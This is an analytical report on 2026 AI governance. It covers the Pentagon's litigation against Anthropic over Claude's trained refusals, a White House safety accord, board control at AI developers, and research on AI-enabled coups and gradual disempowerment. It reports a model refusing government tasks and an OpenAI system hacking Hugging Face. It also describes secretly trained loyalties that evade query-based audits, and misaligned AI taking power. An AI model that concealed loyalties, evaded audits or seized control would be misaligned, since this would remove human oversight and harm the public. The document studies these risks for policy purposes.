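The judges also saw different risks in the same technology. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority focused on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery. These had more than once stopped the model from carrying out government users' requests. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would do what the military needed.

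Lin gave such incidents much less weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had requests refused because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began with an executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. By the end of the case, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model and was relying on a lack of trust.

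Lin's account of the motive is persuasive. The day after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic, one of its under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos. The appeals court is more convincing on a buyer's right to avoid a product that may decline a task. Lin herself accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but she objected to the penalties that went beyond this choice.

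Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what may count as a supply-chain risk. If a developer can lose its government business for training a model to refuse certain tasks, other developers have a reason to train in fewer refusals.

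Restricting Claude was difficult for the Pentagon and risked large losses for Anthropic. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. The government had called Claude dangerous but could not stop using it at once, a sign of how quickly it had become entrenched. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, describing Anthropic's potential losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

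Lin granted a permanent injunction and struck down the designation before her, but the other designation remained in force (Gellis and Masnick, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Federal agencies had begun dropping Claude on the day of Trump's order, and more than eight months later the courts had not finished deciding whether the government was allowed to do this.

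### A "morally binding" commitment

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Amodei attended a White House lunch with Trump and the heads of other technology companies. Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* sets out its terms. Each company will adopt internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and keep them from hacking other systems. It will hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of its board will review what the internal and external auditors find.

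The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoing, but not the Federal Trade Commission. Earlier that day he had promised never to limit AI's growth. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

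Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Some of the companies were already doing much of what they promised. The accord allows for its steps to become law later, but House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive".

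The commitment is easy to correct because it changes little. The board committee may be its most useful part, since directors who receive an alarming audit can no longer say they did not know about the problem, though their ability to stop an AI system depends on who appoints them.

### The FTC inquiry and Anthropic's draft bill

The FTC, which Trump left out, was already investigating. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had ordered both companies to produce documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported in October that the agency had later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. The FTC was using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it did not need Congress to pass an AI law.

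This power can apply to a company's models as well as its paperwork. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, and required it to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Anthropic has said the current inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. But the FTC has to show that a company deceived or unfairly harmed consumers, so it would be harder to act against a developer that described a dangerous model honestly.

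On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

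After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge between itself and the government. The difficulty lies in the standard of proof. Suppose a model has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with a cost of H, and holding it back for further tests costs D. Holding it back is worthwhile if:

p × H > D, or p > D/H

If the catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the delay, a probability above 0.1% justifies waiting. A judge who had to find the catastrophe imminent would presumably require a much higher probability, and so would allow the model's release.

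The evidence on current models would rarely satisfy such a judge. In its October review, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be probably low but could not rule out misalignment. When the evidence is this weak in both directions, the side with the burden of proof is likely to lose. Under the leaked bill, that side would be the government, which would also depend on the developer for much of its evidence.

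### Who can overrule a chief executive

Within a company, the board of directors can normally dismiss the chief executive, so the people who choose the board have the final say. The leading developers differ widely in who chooses the board.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Main weakness as a check on the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority, under rights that Anthropic phased in | Shareholders can change the trust if a large enough majority agrees |
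| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Most of its directors also sit on the company's board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, who has about 61% of the votes | The chief executive controls the vote |
| SpaceX | Musk, who has most of the votes | The chief executive controls the vote |

Anthropic set up its trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to weigh its public mission against its investors' interests. The trust acts only through the directors it elects, so it cannot itself cancel a training run. Project Glasswing and the six-week delay did not test the trust's power, because the company's management wanted both restrictions. Its power would be tested if a board majority elected by the trust told Amodei to delay a model he wanted to train.

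OpenAI's foundation can intervene more directly. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who therefore have grounds to step in if the company ignores the terms. But the committee can act only on problems it hears about, and Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about its models' security months before one of its systems hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

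OpenAI is also the only developer whose board has tried to remove a chief executive in a crisis. In November 2023 the non-profit's directors dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had full legal authority to remove him, but keeping him out would have meant losing most of the company, which in Collingridge's terms made the correction too damaging to carry through.

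Founders at Meta and SpaceX hold shares with extra votes, which at Meta means ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction s of a company in such shares and everyone else has one vote per share, then:

founder's share of the votes = 10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

Zuckerberg has roughly 13% of Meta's shares and roughly 60% of the votes. He would keep a majority of the votes with just over 9% of the shares. He can therefore replace the directors who will sit on the board committee that Meta promised at the White House. He can act quickly if he sees a danger, but nobody inside Meta can force him to act if he doesn't.

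### Two fears

Hegseth expressed a common fear when he wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei accepts that military decisions belong to the government. But the fear extends well beyond weapons, since voters also had no say in who could use Mythos to defend their computers, or in how long Anthropic should wait before training its next model. Even people who approve of both decisions cannot be sure they will approve of the next one, particularly at a company that one founder controls.

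Others are more afraid of the state. A government that can threaten a developer's whole business over a contract term can also make the developer drop protections that restrain the government, such as a ban on mass surveillance. Zuckerberg gave a similar warning in his August manifesto. The worry seems to extend beyond executives, since Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit include former national security officials, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

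Concentration strengthens both the fear that AI developers will escape accountability and the fear that a government will misuse its power over them, because a few companies make decisions that affect everyone and a government has only those few to pressure. Remedies for one fear can also worsen the other. A strong licensing office would make developers accountable, but it would give a president who disliked one of them an easier way to punish it than procurement law. A strict requirement of court approval would protect developers from that president but leave the public exposed while the case went on.

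The choice is harder because political institutions act slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. One compromise would be a short emergency block that officials could impose on limited evidence and that would lapse unless a court soon confirmed it. The European Commission's interim order on WhatsApp was somewhat similar, since it took effect before the Commission had proved its case. A wrongful two-week block would cost a developer far less than Anthropic stood to lose in 2026. Two weeks would also give a judge time to hear from any evaluators the developer had allowed to see the model.

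## Whether concentrated control could become permanent, 2025 to 2026

A judge can order a government to leave a developer alone, or a developer to withdraw a model, but the order has no effect unless officials and company staff carry it out. Presidents and chief executives also depend on other people's work. Several researchers argue that AI could end this dependence, allowing a small group to take power and perhaps never lose it. Others expect people to lose power gradually without anybody seizing it, and some doubt that either will happen.

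### The argument from human cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators rely on other people. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, any of whom may refuse an order, leak a plan or leave. Most of OpenAI's staff used this power in 2023, when they threatened to resign after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were protecting him, so the power to refuse does not always restrain the person at the top.

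The argument that AI could remove this check rests on four premises:

- Other people's ability to refuse has restrained those in power.
- AI systems will be able to do the work of the people who might refuse.
- These systems will obey one person or a small group.
- Nobody else, such as a rival company, a court or a foreign state, will stop that group in time.

Refusal is a stronger check on plans that need many people. Suppose a plan needs n people, and each has a probability q of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is:

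(1 − q)ⁿ

If each person involved has a 1% chance of making the plan fail (q = 1%), the plan has a 90% chance of surviving if it needs 10 people, 37% if it needs 100, and less than 1% if it needs 500. If AI does all the work, the plan needs no other people (n = 0) and the leader no longer faces this risk.

Real people do not decide independently whether to obey. Leaders choose loyal followers, soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and many rulers have found enough people to carry out terrible orders. People's ability to refuse is therefore a real but unreliable check. Rozenshtein (2025) applies a similar idea to the American presidency in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. He argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations. For example, no president can personally supervise every federal employee, but an AI system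 might be able to read everything those employees write.

Whether AI can replace all these people depends on future progress. Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking. AI has come closest to this in hacking, judging by what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. Replacing soldiers also requires manufacturing robots, so it will probably happen later than replacing programmers or office staff.

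Davidson and colleagues calculate that a single project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI by 2030, if the AI needs no more computation than a human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as an employee, giving the project the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. Nobody knows how much computation such a system would need. But if it took a hundred times as much as a brain, the project would still have the equivalent of 50 to 500 million workers, more than any army or company employs.

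The premise that AI systems will obey whoever controls them is less certain, because developers can train models to refuse some requests, as Anthropic did with Claude. A model's refusal could partly replace a soldier's as a check on power, but copies of one model will mostly make the same decision, whereas soldiers each decide for themselves. If someone retrains the model to comply, all of its copies lose the restriction at once.

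### How AI could make a coup easier

A leader could openly build a workforce of AI systems that puts the leader's orders above everyone else's. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a country replaces soldiers with AI-controlled robots during a dangerous standoff with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. In some situations the robots would obey illegal orders, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

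The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could tell these systems to build hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation could pass it on, until an army bought a system that was secretly loyal to the chief executive. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them. An audit that relies on queries could easily miss this loyalty, because an auditor who doesn't know what triggers it may never enter the query that reveals it.

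A third danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use these systems to develop weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle, or to hack robots that the army already owns. They might not need most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties harder to find, because the auditors would be using weaker AI than the people they were auditing.

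Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to follow the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. They want independent groups to test whether the models keep to these rules, and auditors to examine training data and code as well as the finished model. They say developers' internal security should hold even against senior executives. They also want governments to buy military AI from several providers and make sure that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

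Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot, shows how a government might do this. Anthropic's contract limited government use, much as Davidson and colleagues recommend, and the government tried to shut the company out of defence work for keeping those limits. But removing a safeguard takes time and attracts attention, as that dispute did. Davidson and colleagues also think some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, which safeguards could prevent.

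### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tried to take it. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them. An American company needs customers, whose spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers, who have received about 60% of national income for over a century.

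If AI does the work, companies need fewer employees and strikes lose their force. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each company or country that keeps people in charge risks losing to competitors that don't. Families and employers may also invest less in training people for work they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement. Companies can then use their growing profits to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to change course.

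People might not notice that they were losing economic influence while they were getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and workers receive 60. AI then makes the economy 20 times as large, while workers' share falls to 5%. They now receive 100 units, so they are better off, but they direct very little of the spending, when they used to direct most of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

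Oil-producing countries offer some evidence for the part of the argument about governments. Several of their governments rely largely on oil revenue and give citizens little say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. Norway still needs its citizens' work, however, so it is only a partial test. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) is more pessimistic and describes modern democracies as the product of unusual conditions that may not last.

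*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A financial crash or a political backlash could interrupt it and give people time to react. People with trustworthy AI could also ask it which policies would leave them powerless, and avoid those. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a warning is not enough if everyone who acts on it falls behind. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

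*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a small group of people ending up in control, while *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how much of the power may pass to AI systems that make most economic and political decisions, some of which may in effect have no owner. A slow process could also leave a few people in charge. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

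| | A few people end up in control | AI systems end up in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | A coup using AI | A takeover by misaligned AI |
| Gradually | Hadshar's oligarchy | Gradual disempowerment |

The likely outcome affects which safeguards are useful. An audit for secret loyalties could prevent a coup, but it would find nothing wrong in a gradual process where every system openly did what its owner wanted.

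### Could a company overpower a state?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) thinks an AI company might become more powerful than its own government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in recent years. She expects this gap to matter much more once AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a company would then make far more progress in a few months.

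A simple model shows the effect. If every company's AI doubles in capability at the same steady rate, the leader's advantage is:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every year, a leader three months in front is 19% more capable than the follower. If progress becomes twice as fast, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, the gap grows to 41%. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Cotra's scenario therefore requires a much larger acceleration than METR estimated. The follower would also reach the leader's present level three months later, unless the leader used that time to stop it.

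In Cotra's scenario, the leading company's AI becomes so capable that no other AI can defend against it. The police and the army would have to buy protection from the same company that might threaten them. If the company had trained this AI to obey its chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), Altman considers a similar endgame possible, in which one company can "melt everyone else's GPUs".

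Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would need to check compliance with both rules. The first rule would prevent exclusive access, but it would also have prevented Anthropic from restricting Mythos Preview to defenders. The second would work only as well as the law itself, which a ruler who controls the legislature can change.

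A reader of her essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise AI companies. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) explains that the US Constitution requires "just compensation" for private property but does not otherwise limit what the government may seize, including shares. In his simplest example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, so the government could take control of it for $200 million. Anthropic hoped for a stock-market valuation of $1.4 trillion, but Porcaro thinks the government might pay much less for the company.

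### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an article from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If someone thought there was a 50% chance of both, this route would add about 11.5 percentage points to their overall estimate.

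By nonplus's estimate, scenarios in which a head of government takes part make up more than half of the risk. In one of the two likeliest, an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI. In the other, an elected leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. nonplus rates these lower mainly because a government can see a company's power growing and step in. A head of government already commands the army and police and has less to overcome.

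The figures combine one writer's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Small changes in the inputs can change such results a lot. For example, if an outcome requires four steps, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the outcome has a 13% chance. At 50% per step the chance is 6%, and at 70% it is 24%. The 23% is therefore best read as a judgement that the risk is substantial. The reason for ranking governments above companies is more useful, because readers can check it against what governments can do now.

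Cotra could reply that the ranking depends on a government acting before it needs the company's AI to defend itself. The Pentagon could order its units to remove Claude because it had other suppliers. If only one company's AI could protect the country from attack, removing it might be too dangerous to try. To avoid this, a government would have to act while several developers still had similar capabilities.

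### Rivals and slow adoption

Close competition is one reason to doubt that any company could take over. Governments can switch to a rival supplier, and employees who object to their company's plans can work for a competitor. Foreign states are another obstacle. Some have nuclear weapons, so a coup in one country would not automatically give its leaders control of the rest.

Competition protects less well against a head of government, who may have authority over every developer in the country. If one developer refuses, the head of government can turn to another that agrees, as the Pentagon did. Cotra adds that a close race leaves developers less time to make their systems safe. Davidson and colleagues think very rapid AI progress could give one country such a large advantage that whoever seized power there could dominate the world.

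Other critics doubt that AI will change institutions quickly enough. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. A new capability becomes a useful product only after further development, and organisations then need time to trust it and change their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control during this process, and they expect much of people's work to become directing and checking AI. Forethought's unfinished research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes a similar possibility, in which competitors soon catch up and governments cope with whatever changes.

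Slow adoption is a stronger objection to gradual disempowerment, which requires AI to replace people across the whole economy, than to a coup. It would give voters and courts time to find and correct mistakes. A coup requires AI in only a few places, such as a developer's own research department and part of an army. Developers adopt their own models early, and Anthropic's models have probably already sped up the company's research. An army may also rush to adopt AI if it fears a rival will do so first.

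AI could help citizens too. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that people could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. Hadshar told Qureshi that she was excited about tools for making sense of the world and about giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A court or legislature with its own AI would depend less on the president's staff for information, but would still need people to carry out its decisions.

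### Spreading AI more widely

80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* notes that giving many more people access to powerful AI, an obvious remedy for concentrated control, has risks of its own. For example, nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released. If AI made a devastating weapon easy to build, society would have to restrict such systems, and somebody would need enough power to enforce the restrictions. Some people go further and argue that one dominant project would be safer, because it could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI.

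That argument depends on whoever runs the dominant project using its power well, and nobody could correct them if they didn't. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties, rather than keep them secret or release them publicly. They advise against a single centralised project unless other risks make it necessary. Developers could give courts, legislatures and allied governments access through a service that the developers still monitor, without publishing the parameters. Who chooses these parties would matter a great deal, and in Project Glasswing Anthropic alone decided who got access.

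80,000 Hours points out that preventing extreme concentration of power is in almost everyone's interest, including most of those now in power, who might otherwise lose to a rival. Each might still prefer to win, so an agreement to prevent it would probably have to come before anyone had a large lead.

### How long a ruling group could last

Taking power is easier than keeping it forever. If a regime has a fixed chance h of falling each year, its chance of surviving for t years is:

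(1 − h)^t

A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, it has a 95% chance of lasting that long, but it would still probably fall within 700 years. Permanent control would require the yearly risk to approach zero and stay there.

AI could reduce several of the usual risks to a ruler's hold on power. A ruler could use AI to replace allies who might stage another coup, to detect a revolt earlier, and to suppress it without soldiers who might change sides. 80,000 Hours expects the concentration of power to reinforce itself, because people in power would use their AI advantage to secure their position. Davidson and colleagues think rulers could stay in power indefinitely by using AI to preserve and pursue their goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats value lock-in as a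 separate problem from the concentration of power. A ruler's aims could outlast the ruler if AI systems kept carrying them out.

These are reasons to expect longer-lasting regimes, but nobody has evidence about how close to zero their risk of losing power could fall. Foreign rivals would remain a threat unless the ruler had defeated them all. Relying on AI also creates a new danger, because a misaligned system might serve a ruler for years and then take power itself, without other people regaining control.

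*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to AI does not meet this definition while people can still overrule it, replace it and change the institutions that use it. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude in 2026 was far from permanent, because other companies could supply the Pentagon with AI and it could phase Claude out within months. A ministry that had dismissed its staff and bought all its AI from one company would be much closer to permanent reliance, even if it had signed every contract willingly.
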